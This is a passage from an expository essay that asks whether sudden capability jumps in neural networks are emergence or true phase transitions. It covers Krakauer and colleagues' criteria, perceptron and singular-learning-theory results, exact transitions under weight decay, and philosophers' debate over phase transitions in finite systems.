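Krakauer and colleagues list suddenness only under criticality, and even there it has to come with a new organisation. Their list alone is rather permissive, since it includes generalisation and almost any trained network generalises a little. They set a stricter standard in their conclusion, where they ask researchers to identify, at a minimum, the coarse-grained variables that explain a behaviour without reference to individual weights.

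Few researchers who claim emergence in language models try to show that it meets the physical definition. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common beliefs about these models, found at least four uses of "emergent". Some researchers apply it to a property that nobody trained the model to have, and others to a property the model learned from its training data, which is nearly the opposite. A third group means a property that only larger models have, and a fourth adds that it must appear sharply and unpredictably. Rogers and Luccioni would call the second kind "learned". They see no evidence for abilities with no basis in the training data, because nobody has a good method for tracing an output back to the text behind it.

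They accept that language models may be emergent in a looser, philosophical sense, because nobody can yet explain from the weights what a model knows, but they add that the same is true of a small network that classifies the sentiment of a text. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly treats all deep learning as emergent because a network's properties are hard to predict from its parameters. Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a simpler description of the network that works, not just an inability to explain it from its weights.

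### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed. Nobody designed the crystal to do this, and the effect comes from very many silicon and oxygen atoms arranged in the same way. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system extracts its structure from an already complex environment. They find this kind in organisms, brains and economies. Evolution or learning adjusts the parts one by one, so less of the resulting order arises without such adjustment.

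Language models are knowledge-in systems, since they absorb vast amounts of human text, but Krakauer and colleagues do not think this rules out emergence. Evolution shaped birds, for example, yet a flock still has a simple description of its own. It avoids obstacles as a unit, although each bird only avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them. Showing that this is emergence requires knowing both the local rules and the global pattern they produce, and for most abilities of language models nobody knows the local rules.

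*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) defines emergence more strictly, requiring many simple components to produce global order by repeatedly applying a single local rule until the system settles. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers with different weights in each, so it would not meet this definition whatever it had learned. The definition seems too strict for judging capability jumps, because it would exclude them on the basis of architecture alone.

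Absorbing structure from outside does not rule out a phase transition either. Krakauer and colleagues' knowledge-in examples include a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, which stores patterns and recovers a whole pattern from a fragment. Physicists later calculated the network's free energy and found that recall breaks down abruptly when the number of stored patterns exceeds about 14 per cent of the number of neurons. They could describe what the network had absorbed with a single ratio because they assumed that the patterns were random, but human text is much harder to reduce to one number.

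### Whether abilities have phases

Krakauer and colleagues doubt that abilities have clear phases, partly because some jumps become gradual under another metric. In physics, the free energy is analytic throughout a phase, and moving to another phase usually means crossing a singularity. So far, "cannot add" and "can add" only describe low and high scores, as "cold" and "hot" can describe liquid water at two temperatures within the same phase.

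Repeated training runs could help show whether a capability jump involves two distinct states. Near a first-order transition, an intermediate average often comes from a mixture of two states. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent of three-digit sums right. If OpenAI had trained a hundred copies with different seeds, all of them might have scored around 8 per cent, or ten might have scored 80 per cent and the rest zero. The second result would suggest two distinct states, although the split would also have to sharpen with size to count as a phase transition. The seed experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that runs divided into successes and failures. It is therefore fair to doubt that curves with one model at each size show distinct phases, but more runs might remove that doubt.

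Rogers and Luccioni make a simpler objection, that the published curves have too few points to show that a rise is sharp. They expect that models between the usual sizes of 13, 70 and more than 150 billion parameters would reveal a smooth transition. GPT-3's addition scores jumped somewhere within a 13-fold increase in parameters. Those scores are consistent with a rise that spans the whole interval or only a hundredth of it.

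Jason Wei replies that the jumps matter even if the curves are smooth, because tasks differ so much in predictability. Developers can forecast some scores from models with a thousandth of the compute, but cannot predict others even from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni call this comparison unfair. The successful forecast comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew the test in advance and had worked to make scaling predictable. The failures come from BIG-Bench tasks that nobody had prepared for in this way. Wei's reply defends the practical interest of the jumps but does not defend comparing them to phase transitions.

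### Whether scale is like temperature

Krakauer and colleagues argue that the "scale" on the horizontal axis of a capability plot resembles temperature only superficially, in that both are single numbers. They say that a change in scale is actually a change in a body of text whose words all depend on one another, in a network's interdependent weights during training, or in both.

The part of the objection about the weights is unconvincing. Heating a glass of water also changes some 10^25 positions and momenta, but these make up the water's state, and the experimenter controls only the temperature. A network's weights are likewise the state it reaches. The developer controls the number of parameters, the text, the length of training and settings such as the learning rate. The objection is stronger for the text, because a model can learn very different things from two collections of the same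 length.

A fixed recipe removes much of the difficulty. If a developer always uses 20 tokens of text per parameter, draws the text from one mixture, and sets everything else by formula, the number of parameters determines all the other settings. The models then lie on a single curve through the space of possible settings. Water follows a similar curve if someone raises its temperature and pressure together by a fixed rule, and its density jumps where the curve crosses the line of boiling points. A different rule would move the jump, and a rule that took the water around the critical point would remove it. A family of models built to one recipe could therefore show a phase transition, but where, and perhaps whether, it occurs would depend on the recipe.

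The GPT-3 family comes close to this ideal because OpenAI trained all eight sizes on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture. The complexity of "scale" is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the jump in the models' ability to add. Another problem is that the number of parameters also measures the size of the system, which the checklist keeps separate from the control parameter.

The objection is much stronger for models that different teams built in different years. Rogers and Luccioni compare Google's BERT, which had 340 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion tokens, with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 70.1 per cent with BERT to 95.7 per cent with PaLM. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the added parameters and how much from the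 added data, and some of the test questions may have been in PaLM's training data.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can still differ in their data and design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would, and six years of better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were nearly independent, since adding them explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less in larger models. Still, a chart that plots scores only against compute would not show these gains as movement along the compute axis.

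Among today's leading commercial models, too, a jump in capability from one model to the next may reflect a change of method more than a change of scale. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, and most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

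The loss-threshold experiments in the previous section used training loss as the control parameter. Kaplan's figures are also evidence against that choice. Developers now follow pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. This second stage can raise a model's abilities while its pretraining loss stays the same. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The evaluation settings differed between models, so the gaps are not exact, but models with the same pretraining loss no longer necessarily perform alike.

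A phase transition can depend on several variables, as boiling depends on temperature and pressure. But a plot of successive commercial models does not follow any known path through the variables that affect capability.

### What a score reveals about the network

Krakauer and colleagues also object that a jump in a score does not show that the network has reorganised globally. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and one large network could memorise most of their sums. Another could learn to add column by column, which takes only 200 cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry) and a rule for passing the carry along. Both might score 80 per cent, but only the second has a short description that predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes. If it sometimes dropped a carry, it would fail only on sums that need one.

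Memorisation may explain some gains in capability. Rogers and Luccioni point out that if the training data contains text similar to a test, a larger model should do better simply because it can store more of that text. They cite a study of three question-answering tests in which about 30 per cent of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training set. Krakauer and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that matches every detail of its environment and so neither forms nor needs a coarse-grained picture of it.

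Krakauer and colleagues apply the same standard to double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Ordinary linear regression can produce the same curve, so they conclude that it is no evidence of emergence, although other researchers had proposed it as a sign. They regard a few studies that did look inside networks, such as one of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, as promising but incomplete.

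This objection to claims of emergence seems right. It has less force against claims of a phase transition, which requires a singularity rather than a reorganisation. Keesom's group detected the transition in liquid helium from its specific heat, years before anyone discovered that the colder liquid flows without friction. An outside measurement can be enough if it is a derivative of the free energy. Nobody has shown that a benchmark score is one, so a score doesn't establish a phase transition either.

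Researchers can also try to measure coarse-graining directly. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, did so in a network of 500 randomly connected units. They left those connections fixed and trained only a small summary of the units' activity, which the network used to predict the next step of chaotic systems such as the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection. Their measure, before a correction for information that pairs of units share, is

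Ψ = I(V; next V) − Σ I(X_i; next V)

Here V is the learned summary, X_i is the activity of unit i, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ψ is high when the summary's current value predicts its future value better than the individual units do.

Ψ fell for about the first 10 passes through the training data, then rose for the remaining 90, completing half of that rise by about the 40th pass. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the targets to leave no temporal pattern to learn, Ψ still fell early on but did not recover. A positive Ψ would have been enough to establish emergence, but it stayed negative throughout because, with so many units, the sum counts shared information repeatedly. The trend therefore suggests growing coarse-graining but does not prove it. It also illustrates the kind of evidence that Krakauer and colleagues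 want, which a test score cannot provide.

### A program that works only when complete

A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds its last loop, and then work perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues use this example to show that a jump in performance is not in itself emergent. Training might build such a program inside a network piece by piece, and the score would jump once the last piece was in place.

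The arithmetic is the same as for exact-match scoring, with the parts of the program instead of the tokens of an answer. If each part is in place with probability q, independently of the others, a program with 20 parts works half the time when q is 0.966, but one with 200 parts does so only when q is 0.9965. The jump sharpens as the program gets longer because the rise happens over a narrower range of q just below 1. But independent parts, like non-interacting spins, produce no singularity, so this narrowing is not evidence of a phase transition.

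This shows that a jump alone does not imply emergence or a phase transition. It is less clear whether networks learn this way. Training changes weights in directions that reduce the loss, so it is unlikely to build a part that does nothing until all the others exist. The parts may be separately useful for other tasks, in which case the arithmetic that treats them as independent could be roughly right. Or each new part may make the next one more useful, in which case the parts would interact, as a phase transition requires.

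The finished program might also be emergent in the physical sense. A network that adds column by column has a description far simpler than its weights. On the account of Krakauer and colleagues, having such a description would make the network emergent, whether it learned to add suddenly or slowly.

### Emergence and phase transitions can occur separately

Air is an example of emergence without a phase transition. A cube of air 10 nanometres across holds about 25 molecules, and random motion changes that number by about 20 per cent, so density is hardly a useful variable. The variation falls to about 0.6 per cent in a cube 100 nanometres across and 0.02 per cent in one a micrometre across. Fluid dynamics gradually becomes a good description as the volume grows, with no singularity in the free energy.

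Krakauer and colleagues give no example of the reverse, but physics has one in the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980 as a simplified picture of a disordered magnet. It has N spins and therefore 2^N microstates, each with an energy drawn independently at random from a bell curve with mean zero and variance N/2. Let e be the energy per spin. For large N, the number of microstates near a given e is roughly

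exp[N(ln 2 − e²)]

The exponent is positive only when e lies between −0.83 and +0.83 (0.83 is the square root of ln 2), so there are almost no microstates outside that range. At temperature T, each microstate has a weight of exp(−Ne/T). The total weight is largest where ln 2 − e² − e/T is largest, which is at e = −1/(2T). As the system cools, e falls until it reaches −0.83, at a temperature of about 0.60. Below that temperature, the system has no lower microstates to move into, so e stays at −0.83.

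As the system cools through this point, its energy is continuous, but its specific heat per spin drops from about 1.39 to zero. The free energy is therefore non-analytic, and the model has a true phase transition in the limit of infinite N. Above the transition, the spins have a simple description: each is as likely to point up as down. Below it, the system is stuck in the few microstates that were randomly assigned the lowest energies. The spins in these microstates form no pattern, and the only way to find the microstates is to search the full list of 2^N energies. Bulk quantities such as the energy follow simple laws both above and below the transition. Cooling thus produces a singularity but removes the simple description of the spins, which is why the criticality condition of Krakauer and colleagues requires a new description as well as a sudden change.

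## The case that learning theory contains exact first-order transitions

The random energy model has a free energy because it assigns an energy to every microstate. A neural network's training loss assigns an energy to every setting of its weights, so learning can have a free energy too.

Take a network that assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, and L(w) is the average loss over n training examples when the weights are w. A Bayesian statistician starts from a prior, π(w), which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the probability that the network gives to all n right answers, exp(−nL(w)), and dividing by the total, Z, gives the posterior:

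p(w) = π(w) exp(−nL(w)) / Z

This is a Boltzmann distribution, which statistical mechanics uses to assign probabilities to microstates. Each setting of the weights is a microstate with energy nL(w), and the temperature is one. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) sets out the full correspondence. The prior takes the place of the count of microstates, and the partition function Z becomes the marginal likelihood, which statisticians use to compare models. The free energy is F = −ln Z.

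Each new example multiplies Z by the probability that the learner gave to the right answer, averaged over the posterior on its weights. The free energy F therefore rises by the learner's loss on that unseen example. For a Bayesian learner, the average test loss is the slope of F as n grows, so a sudden fall in test loss is a kink in F.

Gradient descent trains a network by moving its weights in small steps that lower the loss. Langevin training also adds random noise to each step. If the steps are small and training reaches equilibrium, the time the network spends near weights w is proportional to exp(−U(w)/T), where U is the loss plus any penalty on large weights and the temperature T depends on the size of the noise. The usual penalty, weight decay, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so its exponential is a bell curve and acts as a prior. *Grokking as a First Order Phase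 Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) uses this equivalence to treat a training algorithm as Bayesian inference. *Lecture notes* (2026) on feature learning adopts the Bayesian framework because it does not depend on a particular learning rule. In these notes, the number of training examples can serve as a control parameter, and transitions come from the competition between energy and entropy, as in a magnet.

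### Perceptrons

Physicists found a first-order transition in learning in 1990. Géza Györgyi studied the perceptron, a single unit that outputs yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, and restricted each weight to +1 or −1. In his setup, a "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron has to find weights that reproduce the labels. Györgyi calculated that the student jumps to perfect generalisation at a critical number of examples per weight.

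A counting argument explains the jump. Let R be the overlap between student and teacher, which is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if half of them do. A student with overlap R gives the wrong answer on a fraction arccos(R)/π of random inputs. Let exp[N s(R)] be the number of students with that overlap, and let the teacher label αN examples. The average number of these students that get every example right is then

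exp{N [s(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]}

The first term in the square brackets counts students, and the second is negative because each example eliminates some of them. When α is a little below 1.45, the bracket is positive for R near 0.7, so a vast number of students fit all the data while getting about a quarter of new inputs wrong. When α is above 1.45, the bracket is negative for every R below 1, and only the teacher's weights fit all the data. The average overstates the typical number of students that fit, because a few unusual sets of examples eliminate far fewer students than most sets do. A more careful calculation puts the transition at about 1.25 examples per weight.

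This model meets every item on the checklist from the first section. It has a free energy, a control parameter (α), an order parameter (R) that jumps, and a size (N) that can go to infinity while α stays fixed. Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby developed the method for a wider family of networks in 1992. Hong and Hong recount that a review by Kinzel in the same decade connected such thresholds to the energy landscapes and broken symmetries of condensed matter. So a learning system can, in principle, have a phase transition in the physicist's sense. It remains uncertain how far the result extends beyond simple models with random data.

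### Watanabe's formula

Nobody can count the settings of a deep network's weights as easily as those of a perceptron. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over some two decades, replaces the count with an approximation. For a region of weights whose lowest average loss is L, it gives

F = nL + λ ln n

The number λ is the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient when it describes the neighbourhood of one solution. It measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines λ by the volume of weights whose loss is within c of the minimum, which shrinks in proportion to c^λ as c goes to zero.

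The formula follows from this definition. The factor exp(−nL(w)) in the posterior sharply reduces the weight of any setting whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The region's total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times the volume within 1/n of the minimum, which is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is roughly nL + λ ln n.

In an ordinary statistical model such as linear regression, the loss near its minimum is a sum of squares with one square per parameter, and λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so the loss is flat in some directions and λ is smaller. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, gives the example of a loss that has ten variables but is a sum of only eight squares, so λ is 4 rather than 5.

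Flat directions can also cross, which has a larger effect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the loss a²b² on a square where a and b each run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero along both axes. About 5.6 per cent of the square has a loss below 0.0001, compared with 0.008 per cent for the ordinary loss a² + b². The learning coefficient, λ, is 1/2 for a²b² and 1 for a² + b², although both have two parameters. For this reason, Lau, Furman and colleagues propose in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that λ replace the number of parameters as a measure of a network's effective complexity.

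Watanabe's formula makes a transition likely whenever one solution is simple and another is accurate. The advantage of lower loss grows in proportion to n, but the cost of complexity grows only as ln n. Suppose that region B has a loss lower than region A's by 0.01 per example and a λ higher by 5. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 5 ln n, which happens near n = 4,170. (They are also equal near n = 1, but the formula holds only for large n.)

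| Training examples, n | B's advantage in loss, 0.01n | B's extra cost in complexity, 5 ln n | Posterior probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 2 in 100 billion |
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 per cent |
| 3,920 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 10 per cent |
| 4,168 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 50 per cent |
| 4,420 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 90 per cent |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 99.9 per cent |

This is the two-state system from the first section, with regions of weights in place of phases. The share of the posterior in B rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 500 examples, or 12 per cent of the critical number, so the transition is visibly rounded at this size. If the difference in λ were 500 instead of 5, the critical number would be near 671,000 and the same rise would take about 475 examples, or 0.07 per cent of it. An exact singularity therefore requires the model to grow with the data, as it does in the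 perceptron.

A sharp transition in the posterior can produce a very small step in the loss curve. The test loss per example is the slope of F, L + λ/n, so moving from A to B lowers it by 0.01 − 5/4,170, or about 0.009.

The location of the crossing is less certain than it appears in the table, because the full formula has smaller terms. One term subtracts (m − 1) ln ln n, where m, the multiplicity, is 2 for crossing valleys such as those of a²b² and 1 for a simple bowl. If B had a multiplicity of 2 and A of 1, the crossing would come about 240 examples earlier. The formula also has constant terms that nobody knows for a realistic network. Murfet told Filan that these unknown terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions from occurring, even in toy systems. For the same reason, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) expresses more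 confidence in predicted transitions at large n.

Two solutions can also compete when they fit the training data equally well, in which case λ determines which one the posterior favours (*Patterning*, 2026). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this to grokking, with a solution of smaller λ overtaking one of larger λ as n increases. It describes the possible result as a sharp switch and a first-order Bayesian transition.

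The switch is sharp only if the difference in λ is large. With equal losses, the odds between the two solutions change in proportion to n raised to the power of that difference. Raising a solution's probability from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies its odds by 81. This takes 2.4 times as much data if the difference is 5, which is a gradual change, but less than 1 per cent more data if the difference is 500.

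### Transitions without noise

Training without noise can also have an exact transition in a finite network. In *Zeroth, first, and second-order phase transitions in deep neural networks* (2023), first released in 2022 as *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda used weight decay as the control parameter. They proved that a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) has a second-order transition, and that a network with more hidden layers has a first-order one.

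The smallest example has one weight per layer and no non-linear units. The input x has a variance of one, the correct output is ηx, and the network with one hidden layer computes w₁w₂x. With weight decay of strength β, its loss is

(η − w₁w₂)² + β(w₁² + w₂²)

For a given product w₁w₂, the penalty is smallest when both weights have the same size, σ. When β is above η, the penalty outweighs any gain in accuracy, and the lowest loss is at σ = 0, where the network ignores its input. When β is below η, the lowest loss is at σ² = η − β, so the weights grow continuously from zero as β falls. The minimum loss is η² when β is above η, and η² − (η − β)² when β is below it. Its first derivative with respect to β is continuous at β = η, but its second derivative jumps from −2 to 0, so the transition is second order even in Ehrenfest's original sense.

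A network with two hidden layers has three weights. With η = 1, its loss is (1 − σ³)² + 3βσ². The point σ = 0 is always a local minimum, because for small σ the penalty, proportional to σ², exceeds the reduction in error, proportional to σ³. As β falls, a second minimum appears at β = 0.472 and becomes the lower of the two at β = 0.397. There the best network jumps from outputting 0 to outputting 0.5x. Its squared error falls from 1 to 0.25 and its weight penalty rises from 0 to 0.75, so the total loss is continuous. The slope of the minimum loss with respect to β jumps from 0 to 1.89, which makes the transition first order. Ziyin and Ueda also identify a latent heat at such a transition.

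The theorem that finite systems have no phase transitions applies only above zero temperature, so it does not rule out this kink in a network with three weights. Ziyin and Ueda define the free energy as the minimum of the loss, which is the limit of −T ln Z as T goes to zero. At zero temperature, the network occupies only the state of lowest loss, so there is no sum over states to smooth the kink. If Langevin training added noise at a small temperature T, the change from one minimum to the other would spread over a range of β of about 2.3T.

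The result is exact, but it is weaker evidence of collective behaviour than boiling is. In boiling water, the kink requires a vast number of interacting molecules, whereas here the absence of noise is enough.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) extends the analysis to deep linear networks with many inputs and outputs. The data contain several independent directions, each with its own strength η, and the network learns them one at a time as β falls, strongest first. The order parameters are how strongly the network has learned each direction. For η of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, a network with one hidden layer has continuous transitions at β equal to those strengths. With two hidden layers, the transitions are first order and occur at β of 0.371, 0.179 and 0.080.

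Ladewig and colleagues obtain exact transition points by assuming unlimited data whose directions line up conveniently. They also give some numerical evidence that the pattern carries over to non-linear networks. The first-order case shows hysteresis, the last item on the checklist, because training without noise can leave a network trapped in whichever local minimum it reaches first. If a three-weight network starts with its weights at zero, they stay there however far β falls, but one trained at low β keeps working until β rises past 0.472.

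Weight decay can be connected to capability jumps through the amount of data. If the penalty on the weights stays fixed while the loss is summed over n examples, dividing the total by n gives an effective weight decay β proportional to 1/n. Adding data then has the same effect as reducing weight decay, and the network acquires new directions at particular values of n. This connection disappears if developers average the loss over examples and keep β fixed, as is common in practice.

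### Two-layer networks and the droplet phase

Rubin and colleagues come closest to connecting the physical definition with a well-known jump in machine learning. They study two networks, each with one hidden layer and two trainable sets of weights, and derive a first-order transition in both at non-zero temperature in the limit of infinite size.

In the first task, a teacher computes a function of d random inputs, and a student network with N hidden neurons learns to imitate it. The teacher combines its inputs into a single number z using fixed weights w*, and outputs z + ε(z³ − 3z). The linear part of this function is easy to learn, and the cubic part is hard. The second task is addition modulo a prime P, a standard test for grokking. It works like adding hours on a clock with P hours, and the network has to output the correct hour.

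The order parameter in the teacher–student task is the overlap w·w* between one hidden neuron's incoming weights and the teacher's. An overlap near 0 means the neuron is unrelated to the teacher, and an overlap near ±1 means it has specialised. In the modular task, the order parameter measures how strongly a neuron's weights follow a wave of a particular frequency around the cycle of input numbers.

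A hidden layer has many interacting neurons, which would normally make the posterior intractable. Rubin and colleagues simplify it with a mean-field approximation, in which each neuron responds only to the average output of the whole network. The neurons then become statistically independent, and the probability that one of them has overlap Φ takes the form

p(Φ) ∝ exp[−d S(Φ)]

The function S does not grow with the input dimension d, so d plays the role of system size. S increases as the weights move away from their prior and decreases as the network's remaining error falls. As d goes to infinity, only the lowest points of S matter.

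The balance between cost and benefit depends on a single combination of settings, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction:

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of training examples, σ² is the noise level, and σ_a² sets the scale of the output weights. When u is small, S is lowest at Φ = 0. For ε = −0.3, two other minima, near Φ = +1 and Φ = −1, become as low as the one at Φ = 0 when u reaches about 30.2. This value of u is specific to that setting.

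Doubling the number of examples quadruples u, and doubling the number of hidden neurons halves it, so a wider network is further from the transition if everything else is fixed. By contrast, GPT-3's addition scores jumped as the models gained parameters while the amount of training text stayed constant. The two cases differ too much to contradict each other, but the theory does not directly explain jumps with model size.

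Rubin and colleagues find three phases as u increases. In the first phase, every neuron fluctuates around zero overlap. The weights adapt somewhat to the task, but their distribution remains a single bell curve. In the second, some neurons have specialised and others have not, so the distribution is a mixture of bell curves. In the third, all the neurons have specialised.

They compare the middle phase to droplets in a vapour. When someone compresses vapour at a constant temperature, its pressure rises until liquid becomes equally favourable and droplets form. If all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would fall and vapour would be favourable again. So only a fraction condenses, just enough to keep the two phases in balance, and the fraction grows as the volume shrinks. In the network, the remaining error acts like the pressure. It pushes neurons to specialise, but each neuron that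 specialises reduces the error, which weakens the push on the others.

Because of this feedback, the network's average output does not jump, even though a single neuron's overlap can take two sharply different values with none in between. The average stays constant up to the transition and then starts to change, as the fraction of liquid does in a compressed vapour. In the modular task with P = 401 and N = 1,000, the mixed phase begins when the noise level σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the error shrinks by 30 per cent, and its curve has a corner at each end but no vertical step. The transition is first order because two phases coexist, but a plot of test error alone could easily suggest a continuous transition.

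To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks on the teacher–student task with different seeds and data, starting from 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. At those settings, u equals 30.2 when σ² is 0.18. The networks began to learn the cubic part at about that noise level, and the onset became sharper as the researchers scaled up the whole system. The measured distribution of overlaps agreed well with the predicted one before the transition, but less well close to it.

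Specialising appears to let a network learn from much less data. Rubin and colleagues estimate that a network with fixed internal features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, compared with the 3,000 they used. A network that specialises can use the easy linear part to find which combination of inputs matters, then reuse that combination to learn the cubic part. The researchers add that proving a real change in data requirements would take further work.

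### How much the exact results assume

The transition that Rubin and colleagues describe is exact only in a limit where the width, the input dimension and the number of examples all go to infinity at suitable rates, and the output weights become small. The result also assumes that Langevin training has reached equilibrium, whereas grokking is usually a change during training. The control parameters are the amount of data, the noise and the width, not training time.

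To simplify the mathematics, Rubin and colleagues also replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. This makes training error and test error the same, so the theory lacks the defining feature of grokking, a period in which the network fits its training data but fails on new data. In the modular task, the theoretical network sees the entire addition table and has no unseen sums to generalise to. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation removes the gap between training and test error, and they report experiments with finite data in which both the gap and the feature learning appear. The theory therefore explains an abrupt change in what the neurons represent, which may well be the cause of grokking, but it does not explain the delay between fitting and generalising.

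The modular calculation also uses a penalty on the sixth power of the weights' Fourier components, chosen so that the frequencies separate. Rubin and colleagues report that a more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results in an approximate calculation.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, developed a theory for two-layer networks of finite width under a form of Langevin training. It predicts that a network abruptly aligns with its target as the noise falls or the amount of data grows. The basic version predicts the onset roughly correctly but greatly underestimates how much generalisation improves afterwards. The theory matches the measured learning curves once it includes a feedback in which the inputs a network already uses become easier to use further. *Sharp feature-learning transitions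 and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) analyses an ideal Bayesian learner in networks whose width grows with the input dimension. With two hidden layers, learning begins with a discontinuous jump in the overlaps of both layers once the number of examples is comparable to the number of first-layer weights.

These results all concern artificial tasks with a known teacher or a simple rule. Yallup looked for first-order transitions in small networks trained on real data. He used five standard classification datasets, including sonar echoes, heart disease and wine quality, and networks with 528 to 1,280 parameters. He calculated how the posterior probability is distributed over the training loss. At a first-order transition, this distribution has two peaks separated by a valley, which deepens as the system grows.

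Yallup first tried his method on an artificial posterior with 90 per cent of its probability in a narrow spike and the rest spread over a broad background. The method showed the two peaks, with a barrier between them that grew with the number of dimensions. The usual approach, which cools the system gradually, never found the spike. It underestimated ln Z by about 2.3, which is ln 10, because it covered only the background, a tenth of the total. Yallup's method is a stronger test because an ordinary sampler can miss a first-order transition entirely.

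On the real datasets, he found no sign of a first-order transition. The scan could not separate peaks whose total losses differed by less than a few units, and it covered only one training-set size per dataset. It could therefore have missed a transition at a much larger training-set size, just as a scan at 1,000 examples in the worked example with regions A and B would have found B with a probability of 2 in 100 billion.

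## Whether a finite network can have a phase transition

The exact transitions in the previous section needed either training without noise or a limit of infinite size. Most networks train with some noise, and even the largest has a finite number of weights. On the strict definition, no such network has a phase transition, however steeply its scores rise. The usual reply is that a kettle of water also has a finite number of molecules, yet its boiling counts as a phase transition. Philosophers of physics have argued about this reply since the late 1990s, and their answers affect what would count as evidence of a phase transition in a network.

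### The kettle

Callender (2001), in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously*, sets out the problem as four propositions that cannot all be true:

1. Real systems have finitely many particles.
2. Real systems have phase transitions.
3. A phase transition occurs when the partition function has a singularity.
4. Statistical mechanics governs phase transitions.

Some writers, such as the chemist Ilya Prigogine, accept the first three claims and reject the fourth. Prigogine concluded that phase transitions are emergent properties that Newtonian physics alone cannot explain. Callender rejects the third. He argues that there are good practical reasons to represent boiling as a singularity in thermodynamics, but that the partition function of real water is analytic and only comes close to having a singularity. He admits that nobody can show this directly, because the equations for real substances are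 too hard to solve. His indirect evidence is computer simulations of finite systems, in which the jumps look rounded and smeared. Menon and Callender later argued in *Ch-ch-changes* that finite physics can still explain phase transitions, although they may call for new concepts.

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, reaches a similar view by separating two meanings of "the infinite limit". One is the value a property approaches as a series of finite systems grows, and the other is an actual system with infinitely many parts. The property's value in the infinite system can differ from the value it approaches in the finite ones. For example, if you keep stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But the infinitely long object is a cylinder, whose ratio is 2.

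Norton argues that physicists need only the limit that a system's properties approach as the system grows. That limit can contain a jump even when the properties of every finite system vary smoothly, as in the two-state system of the first section. Norton adds that proving that boiling involves a true discontinuity would refute the atomic theory of matter.

An infinitely wide network can behave unlike any useful finite one. Under one common way of scaling the weights, its hidden layers do not change during training, so it cannot learn new features. Tracking how measured properties change as finite networks grow is therefore safer than asking what an infinite network would do.

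Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, disagrees with Callender. He writes that "smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear." He thinks phase transitions are real discontinuities, like a drop breaking away from a dripping tap, and that physics needs singular equations to represent them.

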